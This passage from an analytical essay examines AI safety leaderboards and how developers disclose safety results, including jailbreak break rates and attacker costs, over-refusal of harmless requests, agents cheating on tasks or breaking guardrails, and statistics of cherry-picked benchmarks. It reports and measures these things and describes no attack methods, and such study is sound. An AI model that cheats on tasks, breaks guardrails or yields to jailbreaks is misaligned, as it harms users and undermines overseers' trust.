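This contrast is weak evidence about whether capable models are generally safer. The launch announcement gives capability and safety ranks for only these two models, too few for a rank correlation, and newer models have since replaced both. The same two results could occur with very different correlations if the dashboard had listed, say, 15 models. If only Gemini 3 Pro were out of place, so that eight others each moved up by one, the correlation between capability and safety would be 0.87. If the 13 models besides these two ranked in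 reverse order on safety, it would be −0.58.

### Hallucination in the Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis, the testing company, includes a safety-related measure in its main capability ranking. Version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine evaluations, in which knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each get a quarter of the weight. One of the nine, AA-Omniscience, tests whether a model knows facts and whether it admits when it doesn't. It makes up 15% of the index, with 10 percentage points for accuracy and 5 for avoiding hallucination.

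Artificial Analysis launched its AA-Omniscience test in November 2025. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) argues that most tests encourage guessing, because they penalize a wrong answer no more than an honest "I don't know". The test therefore gives a model one point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero if the model declines. The resulting Omniscience Index runs from −100 to 100. The separate hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right, including those it declined or answered only partly.

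A model can raise its Omniscience Index while its hallucination rate gets worse. In this invented example, a developer releases three versions of a model and tests each on 100 questions:

| Release | Right | Wrong | Declined | Omniscience Index | Hallucination rate | Points added to the Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 40 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 50% | 4.0 + 2.5 = 6.5 |
| Summer | 60 | 24 | 16 | 36 | 60% | 6.0 + 2.0 = 8.0 |
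| Autumn | 76 | 24 | 0 | 52 | 100% | 7.6 + 0 = 7.6 |

The summer release answers more questions correctly than the spring one, so it gains 26 points on the Omniscience Index. But when it can't answer correctly, it is more likely to make up an answer. The Intelligence Index rises by 1.5 points because the gain in accuracy outweighs the penalty for made-up answers, so a reader who sees only the total will not notice the change in behaviour.

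The autumn release shows a problem with the hallucination rate itself. It has learned the answers to all 16 questions that the summer release declined, and it makes no new mistakes. Its rate still jumps to 100%, because the only questions it doesn't get right are now the ones that the summer release also answered wrongly. Learning those 16 answers therefore lowers its Intelligence Index score by 0.4 points.

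As with the summer release, the new leader of the real ranking was much more knowledgeable than the previous one but less likely to decline to answer when it didn't have the correct answer. Claude 4.1 Opus led in November 2025 with an Omniscience Index of 4.8 and a hallucination rate of 48%. By August 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page, Claude Fable 5 led with an index of 43 and an accuracy of 65%. Those figures imply that it answered about 22% of the questions incorrectly and had a hallucination rate of about 63%.

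Users may still be better off with Fable 5, because it made fewer false statements in total. By the same arithmetic, Claude 4.1 Opus answered about 31% of the questions wrong. The higher rate matters most to people who ask about things the model doesn't know.

Hallucination rate alone would be a poor way to rank models. In August 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. At that rate it would earn 4.95 of the 5 points that the Intelligence Index now gives for avoiding hallucination, compared with about 1.9 for Fable 5. The actual points will differ because the current test uses a new set of 3,000 questions, which excludes the 600 of the original 6,000 that Artificial Analysis had published to help developers.

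Two other parts of the Intelligence Index penalise bad behaviour. AutomationBench-AA, which makes up 5% of the index, tests agents on office work and gives no credit for a task if the agent breaks a guardrail (something it had to leave intact). FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test that makes up 15%, gives zero to attempts in which the agent looked up the solution. These rules stop a model from gaining points by cheating, but the resulting score doesn't distinguish incomplete work from bad behaviour. On AutomationBench-AA, an agent that completes 90% of its objectives but breaks a guardrail on every third task scores 60, the same as an agent that completes 60% and never breaks one.

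A composite can also count capability against a model, whereas the Intelligence Index counts it in the model's favor. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes a monitor that gives each model a capability score and a safety score for dangerous fields such as cyberattacks and biology. The riskiest models are those for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. Most of them are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They are far more capable than other models but about equally safe. Over one year, the highest Risk Index of any model rose by 17% for chemical risks and by 50% for loss of control.

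### A separate index for refusals

Artificial Analysis does not count refusals of harmful requests in its Intelligence Index. On 1 December 2026, it launched a separate Safety Index, which its *Toward a safer future* (2026) calls a first step. The index covers 56 models and combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own, which tests whether models still refuse under common attacks. A chart plots Safety Index scores against Intelligence Index scores, so readers can compare models of similar capability.

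The headline score combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, so a model that refuses everything can't get a perfect score. Both sets of requests concern the same types of harm. FORTRESS, one of the public evaluations, already works in a similar way. Scale Labs explains that FORTRESS might pair a request for a plan to copy a crime with a request for a historical account of that crime.

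Artificial Analysis gives refusals more weight because the harms are severe. The exact weight can decide which model wins, as two invented models show:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Score if refusals count double | Score if refusals count fourfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 99% | 70% | 89.3 | 93.2 |
| Balanced | 90% | 95% | 91.7 | 91.0 |

The Safety Index covers less than its name suggests. Artificial Analysis limited the first version to harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It left out bias, manipulation and data privacy, where the right answer depends more on judgement or context, but plans to add some of these later. A high score therefore shows that a model handles a narrow set of requests well, not whether it flatters or deceives its users.

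Comparisons between open and closed models also need care, because Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open models itself, without extra safety filters. This fairly reflects what a determined attacker would face, but a closed model's higher score could come from the filters around it rather than its own training. Industry partners also helped the company choose which harms to test. NVIDIA and Microsoft, its main partners on the accompanying list of risks, both make their own models.

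### Safety scores near the maximum

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models had started a separate safety leaderboard two years earlier. *HELM Safety* (2024) explains that popular leaderboards already reported capability in a fairly standard way, but nothing ensured that major models were given the same safety tests. HELM Safety averages scores from five tests: BBQ for social bias, SimpleSafetyTests for blunt requests about severe harms, HarmBench for a wider range of harmful requests, AnthropicRedTeam for hostile conversations, and XSTest for the balance between caution and helpfulness.

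This ranking has become hard to use because so many models score well. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that most models from 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1. The lowest score in its chart is 0.63 for 2024 models and 0.84 for 2025 models. The report suggests that the tests may no longer be fine-grained enough to show meaningful differences between leading models, a problem known as saturation. Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* and *SimpleSafetyTests* pages both mark the HELM versions of those tests as saturated, with results from 81 models.

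Small gaps near the top can easily be luck. A model that passes 97% of HarmBench's 400 requests has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points from the choice of requests alone. If two models' errors are independent, chance would often produce a two-point gap between them. SimpleSafetyTests has only 100 requests, so its results are noisier. A weak result is also easy to miss in an average, because four scores of 0.99 and one of 0.79 average 0.95.

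Saturated safety tests also tend to drop out of composites. Artificial Analysis publishes a Decision Index for models that specialise in choosing between options. In November 2026, it removed WildGuardTest, a test of recognising harmful content, because of its "high saturation" (Artificial Analysis, 2026). This is sensible, since a test that nearly every model passes can't distinguish between them. But the index then gives developers no reason to keep their scores on that test high. If maintainers don't replace a saturated safety test with a harder one, the composite gradually turns into a capability ranking, as Hugging Face's did in 2024.

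HELM Safety puts HarmBench's requests to the model directly, while the original benchmark also wrapped them in 16 kinds of attack. A near-perfect HELM score therefore mostly shows that models refuse plain requests, not that developers have solved the problem. Harder versions of the same tests are also limited in what they can reveal. Yu and colleagues found that 81% of the benchmarks they reviewed cover only risks that the designers had defined in advance.

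AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests models on 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, child exploitation, self-harm and privacy, and gives them one of five grades from "Poor" to "Excellent". Most models get "Good" or "Very Good" in ordinary use. Stanford HAI reports that nearly every system's score fell under deliberate attack, in some cases by a full grade or more.

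Buyers can't make much use of the second result. MLCommons identifies the attacked models only by number, because that part of the benchmark is still a trial version. Buyers can compare named models only on ordinary use, where the grades are closest together. MLCommons tested some of those models with external safety filters and others without, so the two groups aren't directly comparable. Buyers also can't tell from a single grade over 12 categories whether a model's failures concern defamation or weapons.

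### Costs and break rates

FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, avoids a pass rate altogether. In July 2026 it launched a leaderboard that estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to break a model's safeguards. It ran the same tests on four models and counted a safeguard as broken only if one attack worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives these results:

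| Model | Estimated cost of breaking its safeguards |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all fields tested, $24 for cyberattacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,000; no such attack found |
| Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,000; no such attack found |

A cost is easier to interpret than a grade and can better separate the strongest models. The costs for the strongest and weakest models differ by a factor of more than 200, whereas the leading models' scores on HELM Safety differ by a few hundredths. But the two strongest models still tie, because FAR.AI could give only a lower limit for both.

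The figures depend on FAR.AI's own tools and assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, expertise increased the number of successful attacks about tenfold, so FAR.AI says that a good result doesn't certify a model as secure. The cost also doesn't account for how many harmless requests the safeguards block, so a developer could improve its ranking by making a model less useful.

The security company Gray Swan reports hazards separately and doesn't lead with an overall score. By December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. These are three of its results for models released in November, and lower is better in every column:

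| Model | Chemical misuse: attacks that succeed | Biological misuse: attacks that succeed | Cheating on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

Separate scores show that Gemini 4 Neon trails GPT-6.2 Astra by much more on cheating than on biological misuse, which an average would hide. But the record is patchier. Gray Swan had tested 54 models on chemical misuse but only 20 on cheating, and its report on GPT-6.2 Astra has 16 results while the one on Gemini 4 Neon has 8. Someone comparing many models may find that the results they need are missing.

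Gray Swan's figures also show why a high pass rate can be misleading. In a public competition in November 2026, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models succeeded. If each attempt had an independent 2.8% chance of success, someone who tried 50 times would have a 76% chance of succeeding at least once, even though a model that resists 97.2% of attacks would look close to perfect on a scale like HELM's. For the most resistant model, where 0.3% of attempts succeeded, the chance would be 14%. Real attempts aren't independent, because people learn from their failures and some requests are harder than others, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

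### Whether developers have responded

There appears to be no public case of a developer changing a model, or the wording of an announcement, because of the model's rank on one of these scoreboards. FAR.AI's launch post says that its tests found weaknesses with known remedies, but it doesn't report that any developer applied one. It also notes that developers usually compare a new model's safeguards with those of their own previous model, which doesn't show how either compares with a competitor's.

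Google is the best case to examine because several scoreboards ranked its models low. Gemini 3 Pro came ninth on the Risk Index in late 2025. In July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the two weak models on FAR.AI's leaderboard. In November, attacks about chemical weapons succeeded about four times as often on Gemini 4 Neon as on GPT-6.2 Astra, and attacks about biological weapons succeeded about twice as often. The three scoreboards measure different things, so Google may have improved a good deal over the year without catching up. But the results provide no evidence that a poor ranking led Google to close the gap.

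Rankings could also influence developers indirectly. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, uses results from HELM Safety and the Center for AI Safety's benchmarks in the grades it gives to companies. In its *AI Safety Index* (2025), Anthropic and OpenAI came top with a C+, and Alibaba Cloud came last with a D−. Any one test probably has little effect on these grades. The index has six areas, and the area covering current harms has seven indicators. If all areas and indicators counted equally, each of those seven would make up about 2% of a company's grade.

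The lack of a documented response is only weak evidence that safety rankings don't work. Developers seldom explain why they retrained a model, and Artificial Analysis had published its Safety Index only days before. Still, people began tuning their models for Hugging Face's leaderboard within about a year, and outsiders could see signs of this, but nobody has yet documented similar tuning for a safety ranking.

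## Surveys of which safety results developers publish

A developer can tune a model for a safety test, and can also decide not to publish the result. Several groups have counted which results developers publish. The best-known count compares safety tests with capability tests and shows a real gap in publication between them, though the gap is somewhat smaller than it looks.

### Two tables in the AI Index

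For its 2026 AI Index, Stanford HAI checked which benchmark results developers had reported for seven prominent models. One table covers nine capability benchmarks, including MMLU, GPQA and SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The other covers nine "responsible AI" benchmarks, a term that takes in fairness and truthfulness as well as safety. They include BBQ, HarmBench, WMDP and StrongREJECT, a jailbreak test. These are the totals for each model:

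| Model | Capability benchmarks reported (of 9) | Responsible-AI benchmarks reported (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |

Developers filled 36 of the 63 capability cells (57%) but only 5 of the 63 responsible-AI cells (8%). Stanford HAI concludes that almost all frontier developers report the main capability benchmarks, which slightly overstates reporting in the bottom three rows. Only Claude Opus 4.5 has more than two safety results. GPT-5.2's single result is on StrongREJECT, which no other developer reported, so the table allows a safety comparison between at most one pair of models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Mistral 3 Large.

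Developers run internal evaluations and test their models with simulated attacks, but they rarely publish results on a common set of tests. Stanford HAI therefore cautions against taking empty cells as a sign that developers are ignoring safety. Common tests are hard to choose partly because a fairness measure that suits a hiring tool may not suit a hospital.

### Whether the list of benchmarks understates disclosure

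At least one column in Stanford HAI's table is missing published results. The column for Grok 4.1 is blank, but xAI's model card for it reports results on two of the listed benchmarks, WMDP and Cybench (a set of hacking challenges), according to notes on company documents that the Future of Life Institute compiled for its Summer 2026 index. Adding these results would raise the total from 5 filled cells to 7, or 11%.

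The age of the list probably matters more. Stanford HAI gives dates for seven of the nine responsible-AI benchmarks, ranging from 2021 to 2024. Some of the capability benchmarks are old too, but Stanford HAI counts newer versions of MMLU in the MMLU row. It doesn't do the same in the responsible-AI table, so a developer who replaces an old safety test with a harder one loses a tick. Developers can have good reason to replace a test: Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96% of the Cybench challenges it attempted, and Anthropic considers nearly all tests of that type saturated.

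Stanford HAI's list omits the safety tests that Google reported for Gemini 3 Pro. Google published a separate safety report on the model that covers weapons, hacking, AI research, misalignment and manipulation. Its tests include a virology exam called the Virology Capabilities Test and a set of hacking challenges developed with a third party. By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI had all published results on some version of the virology exam, making it the nearest thing to a shared safety benchmark among leading developers.

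So the table is a poor measure of how much safety testing developers disclose. It is better evidence that outsiders can't easily compare the results. For example, a hacking test that Google runs only on its own models can't show whether Gemini is more dangerous than Claude.

The blank cells also don't show whether developers tend to leave out the safety tests that scaling doesn't improve. Developers mostly left out jailbreak tests and WMDP, which fit that description at least in the 2024 correlation study, but they also left out nearly everything else on the list. A fairer check would add several safety tests on which scores do improve with capability, such as TruthfulQA, and see whether developers publish those more often.

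### Which hazards companies test for

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index covers nine companies and 37 indicators, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. Its staff recorded what each company had documented about its main model, and five of the companies also answered a survey. Seven outside experts then used these notes to grade the companies. The notes on tests for dangerous capabilities and behaviour come to this:

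| Company | Chemical and biological weapons | Hacking | Automating AI research | Scheming and misalignment | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, within its deception tests |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai | No | No | No | No | No |

Five companies filled 22 of their 25 cells, and the other four filled none of their 20. This split suggests that an industry average would be misleading, because the main divide is between companies that publish a good deal about these hazards and companies that publish nothing. The AI Index shows the reverse for Mistral, which has one result there, and Google, which has none.

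One of the cells is blank because of how a company described its test. Z.ai published a score of 43.2% for its GLM-5 model on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find security flaws in real software. The Future of Life Institute didn't count this as risk assessment because Z.ai had presented it as an ordinary measure of ability. Anthropic uses the same benchmark to assess the risk of cyberattacks, so it treats a high score as a sign of greater risk.

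A "yes" in the table doesn't mean that the testing was thorough. A human uplift trial compares how well people do a dangerous task with and without a model's help, which is closer to the real concern than an exam score. None of the nine companies had documented such a trial of its current main model, although Anthropic had run them with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The highest grade the experts gave for risk assessment was a C+, which went to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute can't check what companies report about themselves, so it has to assume that official documents are truthful. One of its reviewers raised the charge of "safety-washing" against companies that market their products as safer when the differences on the largest risks are marginal.

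### How much readers can check

Even the most detailed reports omit much of what an outside expert would need. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined the chemical and biological tests in reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They checked the reporting of each test against STREAM, a checklist for such reports that McCaslin had helped write. For most tests, two of the three researchers independently judged whether the report satisfied each criterion fully, partly or not at all. All three then settled the disagreements and invited the companies to object.

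Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were met only partly, and seven were not met by any report. No report gave an example question, for instance, or stated what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. Individual tests met fewer criteria than the reports did together. One test in the o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly, and another met 8 of 22. No test in the Gemini report met more than five.

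Leaving out expert scores can change what a reader concludes. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed progress but not whether the model's capabilities were worrying. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts took a harder version of the virology test.

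In the o3 report, OpenAI used a version of the virology test in which each question has one right answer, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, which makes the test, later ran both models on a version that requires them to give every correct answer to a question, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier test had probably reached its limit, so OpenAI's figures alone would have made it look as though hazardous knowledge had stopped growing. OpenAI may not have intended this, since SecureBio recommended the harder version only after OpenAI had published its report.

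All three reports date from spring 2025, and Reed and colleagues chose them partly because they were unusually detailed. Other companies' reports at the time were probably worse.

### Bias, privacy and other social effects

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) covers seven safety subjects other than weapons and hacking: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups of people, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs and the working conditions of people who label data. The researchers belong to EvalEval, a coalition that studies how people evaluate AI. They read 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders.

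Each subject received a score from 0 to 3. A vague mention earned 1, a concrete result with little explanation earned 2, and a result with enough detail to interpret earned 3. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64.

The size of this gap is partly due to how the researchers found their sources. They searched for outside studies by subject, so a study of bias entered the sample because it had evaluated bias, but a developer's report scored 0 for any of the seven subjects it left out. The averages therefore show that outsiders explain their tests well and that developers often publish nothing, but not that outsiders are more than three times as thorough when both publish a test. The developers' average also seems to include some later publications. The 186 release reports alone average about 0.56.

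How open a company looks depends heavily on which subjects a survey covers. Anthropic averaged 0.51 in this study, below DeepSeek's 0.77, but the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic its highest overall grade and DeepSeek an F. Reuel and colleagues left out tests for biological weapons, which Anthropic publishes a lot about, and included environmental and financial costs, which it had published almost nothing about.

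The study also offers some direct evidence of why results go missing. In ten interviews with people who work for developers, one said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said that bias wasn't currently a priority and that developers played it down because of the political climate. Another said that environmental impact goes unreported because "companies don't want to make themselves look bad". Sensitive content got the most attention, which interviewees linked to fear of reputational damage. These are only a few people's accounts, and the plainest admission concerns energy use rather than dangerous behaviour. Still, they describe a kind of selective reporting that counts of published results can't detect, because a count doesn't show whether the developer has seen a missing result.

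### Whether disclosure has declined

Between 2024 and 2025, the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 to 40 out of 100. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reveals the size of its training data. Two members of the team independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time.

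The two years used largely different questions, which makes the large fall in scores hard to interpret. Only 9 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the rest were revised. Some became stricter. For example, the index now counts a company's evaluations as reproducible only if the company publishes its code and prompts. The sample also changed. Only 7 companies submitted their own reports, down from 14 the year before, so the researchers gathered information on 6 others themselves, including xAI, which was new to the index and scored 14.

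Newcomers don't explain the whole fall in scores, because six companies that the index scored in both years also lost points: Amazon lost 2, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. But these companies also faced the new questions, so their losses don't measure how much less they disclosed. In a few cases, companies clearly did disclose less. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

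The average is a poor guide to safety results, since only five of the 100 indicators concern assessing a model's risks and another five concern measures to reduce them. Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to publish evaluations of risk, but outsiders usually can't reproduce them.

Reuel and colleagues applied the same scale to every year, so their series is more consistent. Their average score for environmental reporting fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. The trend for bias is less clear. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its first two Llama models but only vaguely for its latest one. The average bias score across all developers had dropped to 0.32 by the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the next quarter. Each quarter covers only a handful of models, so a few detailed reports can change the average a lot.

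### Anthropic's releases in late 2026

The latest of these surveys stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, so none covers how developers presented the safety results of the newest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic's documents from the autumn do show how one leading developer divides the material.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces a model offered in two forms. It opens with gains in coding, reasoning and vision, and with achievements such as a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The opening mentions safeguards mainly to explain why anyone can use Fable but only approved organisations can use Mythos, which has fewer restrictions. A section on safety and alignment comes after those on performance, coding, cybersecurity and science.

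A separate system card, the technical document that accompanies a release, covers safety at greater length. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the card chapter by chapter. The card covers dangerous capabilities, hacking, safeguards and the model's safety as an agent, and includes a report by METR, an outside evaluator. Both documents have a section on cybersecurity, as expected for a skill that customers pay for and attackers could misuse.

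Anthropic also publishes unflattering safety results in these cards. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model gave harmless answers to single requests slightly less often than its predecessor, Opus 5. In longer conversations, it did better on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. As an agent, it had the lowest refusal rate for malicious requests of all the models tested and the highest rate of helping with legitimate and dual-use security tasks. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described mixed results on the standard safety tests. The company also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

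This is evidence against the simplest theory of selective reporting, that developers publish good safety scores and withhold bad ones. But a document that reports some poor results could still omit others. Anthropic also had the highest grade in the Future of Life Institute's index, so other developers may be less candid.

The cards are less useful for comparing companies. Anthropic compares Opus 5.5 with its own earlier model, Opus 5, on harmlessness and on resistance to attacks hidden in the material an agent reads.

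### What benchmark developers know about the use of their tests

Developers of public safety benchmarks often can't tell whether anyone uses them. For *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five benchmark developers from universities and companies and grouped their answers by theme. The interviewees wanted their benchmarks to measure progress, compare companies and help hold those companies to account. One had put a benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but never found out whether other developers had adopted it.

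Interviewees who worked in industry didn't use published benchmarks to evaluate their own companies' systems. They relied on internal tests that they could keep updating in response to attack exercises, user logs and complaints. This supports Stanford HAI's caution that developers may have done a good deal of testing even where a cell is empty. It also means that outsiders may never see the results companies use to make decisions. One interviewee thought that companies often publicise safety benchmarks as part of a "PR campaign", and pointed out that a bad score has no clear consequences.

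Only one of the five regularly updated a published benchmark. The others had no plans to, and one said there was little reason to update a benchmark without any sign that people used it. This neglect could help keep the AI Index's table empty, because if companies don't report results on a public test, its creators may stop maintaining it, which gives companies a better excuse for leaving it out.

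Five interviews are too few to show how common this is, especially since Li and colleagues recruited people through their own contacts and social media. The interviewees also worked mainly on subjects such as mental health, bias and toxicity. Makers of tests for hazardous knowledge may have a different experience, because SecureBio's virology test appears in the safety reports of at least four leading companies.

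## What choosing among many benchmarks does to the numbers

When a developer leaves results out of a table, readers may misread the scores that remain. If a developer runs ten safety tests and publishes the three that came out best, those three will usually show an improvement even if the model hasn't improved. This can happen even when every published number is correct and nobody meant to mislead.

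### Three gains from an unchanged model

Suppose a new model is exactly as safe as its predecessor, and its developer runs both on ten safety benchmarks. Any difference between their scores is then noise. Assume the noise is independent across benchmarks, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 4 points. That standard deviation is realistic, because the choice of questions alone produces this much noise when two models each pass about half of a 300-question test and their errors are independent.

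The chance that all ten differences fall below *x* is Φ(*x*/4)¹⁰, where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z* standard deviations. This is one half when *x* is 6.0, so the largest difference exceeds 6 points about half the time. Over many repetitions, the largest averages 6.2 points, the second largest 4.0 and the third largest 2.6. A developer who publishes only those three will show an average gain of about 4.3 points. The seven unpublished differences average −1.8, so all ten average zero. At least three of the ten differences are positive 95% of the time, so the developer will usually have three gains to publish.

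A reader who assumes that the developer picked the three tests in advance would calculate a standard error of 4/√3, or 2.3 points. The 4.3-point gain would then look nearly two standard errors from zero. But retesting both models with new questions on the same three hazards would, on average, show no gain.

People can select results in this way without noticing. When a score is disappointing, someone checks the code, finds a fault and drops the test, but nobody checks a score that looks good. Such faults can change scores substantially. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) describes a text-matching bug that created a false gap of 48 points on a quiz about AI.

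### How correlation shrinks the effect

The errors on ten benchmarks may not be independent. If every pair of differences has a correlation of ρ, each difference has a shared part with a standard deviation of 4√ρ and a separate part with a standard deviation of 4√(1 − ρ). The shared part moves all ten results up or down together, so it adds nothing to the expected gain from publishing the best three, which is therefore 4.26 × √(1 − ρ).

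| Correlation between differences | Average gain shown by the best three of ten |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3 points |
| 0.25 | 3.7 points |
| 0.5 | 3.0 points |
| 0.75 | 2.1 points |
| 0.9 | 1.3 points |

Even a correlation of 0.5 removes only about 30% of the effect.

The same formula applies if the differences are real but cancel out. A new model might resist jailbreaks better than its predecessor but flatter its users more, with no overall change in safety. The less the tests agree, the more a developer can gain by choosing among them. Kearns's reasoning tasks had an average correlation of 0.64, which would reduce the gain to 2.6 points. In Wang and colleagues' audit of agent-safety tests, the median correlation between benchmarks was 0.22, which would leave 3.8 points. Both correlations come from comparing many different models, so they are only a rough guide to one developer's successive releases,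 but they suggest that selective reporting could distort safety results more than capability results.

### Six choices that multiply

A developer who has already seen the results can choose more than the benchmark. This invented example gives each choice a modest number of options:

| Choice | Options | Possible results so far |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 10 | 10 |
| Metric | 2 ways of scoring the same answers | 20 |
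| Model version | 3 candidates for release | 60 |
| Safeguards | On or off | 120 |
| Prompt and sampling settings | 3 | 360 |
| Comparison model | Own predecessor or a rival | 720 |

There are 120 ways to pick three benchmarks out of ten. A developer who uses the same options for all three can produce 8,640 different tables, and one who varies the options by benchmark can produce about 45 million. Most of these tables would be nearly identical, so the totals exaggerate the developer's freedom. But even a little freedom can raise the average gain. If each benchmark offers two independent results and the developer keeps the better one before picking the best three, the average gain rises from 4.3 to 5.8 points.

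Small changes in the instructions given to a judge model can change safety scores substantially. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to mark six models' answers to HarmBench's 400 requests. The study tested twelve versions of the instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers marked harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the version. A developer who changed the instructions between releases could report an improvement of 24 percentage points for identical answers.

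Using the same instructions for both models removes much of this problem, because stricter wording raised most models' rates together. The gap between DeepSeek V3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 varied by only about 7 points across the twelve versions. DeepSeek V3 came last every time, but several models in the middle changed places. The variation also depended on the topic, ranging from 4.3 points for chemical and biological requests to 39.6 for copyright requests.

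The format of a question can matter as much. Gringras gave models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. On a test of flattery, models scored 19.6 points safer in the open-ended form. GPT-5.2 came first on the multiple-choice version and Claude Opus 4.6 on the open-ended one. The two formats need different scorers, so the gap reflects the whole procedure, not just the models' behaviour.

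Analysts also make choices after scoring. Gringras tested whether models stay as safe when a second copy of the model criticises their answers. In the main analysis, safety fell slightly, by 0.8 points. Gringras then reran the analysis with 384 combinations of nine decisions, such as which models to include, and safety improved by a statistically significant amount in 74.2% of the combinations.

Researchers have measured the other choices less. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites reports of developers publishing only results with safeguards on, which can make a model look less dangerous than it would be after a jailbreak. It also cites companies that compared their models with rivals' outdated scores, though in capability reports. Readers often can't check such details. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found that only 21.2% of full-text academic articles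 on reasoning models state whether the reasoning mode was on. Those articles mostly test models' abilities in fields such as medicine and law, so developers' safety reports may disclose such settings more or less often.

A shared harness removes several of these choices, but the developer still decides which version to submit and which scores to repeat in an announcement.

### Different tests, different winners

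Researchers worried about selective reporting of benchmarks before large language models became popular. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) showed that reporting only twenty hand-picked datasets could make a worthless method look good, and pointed out that outsiders can't tell whether someone chose a subset before or after seeing the results. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) compared two standard algorithms on 66 datasets and found that picking the five most favourable to the weaker algorithm made it look stronger.

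*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) showed that much the same can happen when nobody picks tests to suit a particular method. The paper compared about 55 language models on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, a popular test suite at the time. Across the 70 possible sets of four tasks, six different models ranked first, and almost 60 of the 70 rankings disagreed about the top three. Dehghani and colleagues call this a lottery because a method's reputation depends partly on which tests the research community happened to adopt.

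These three studies concern capability, but the rankings from recent safety tests differ at least as sharply. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Grok 4.20 was the least safe of twelve models on AgentHarm and the safest on AgentDojo. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were among the safest on AgentHarm but had the worst possible score on AgentDojo. Each of the three developers could truthfully cite a test on which its model was among the safest. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) found that the rankings of 26 small models changed from one safety suite to another.

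### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

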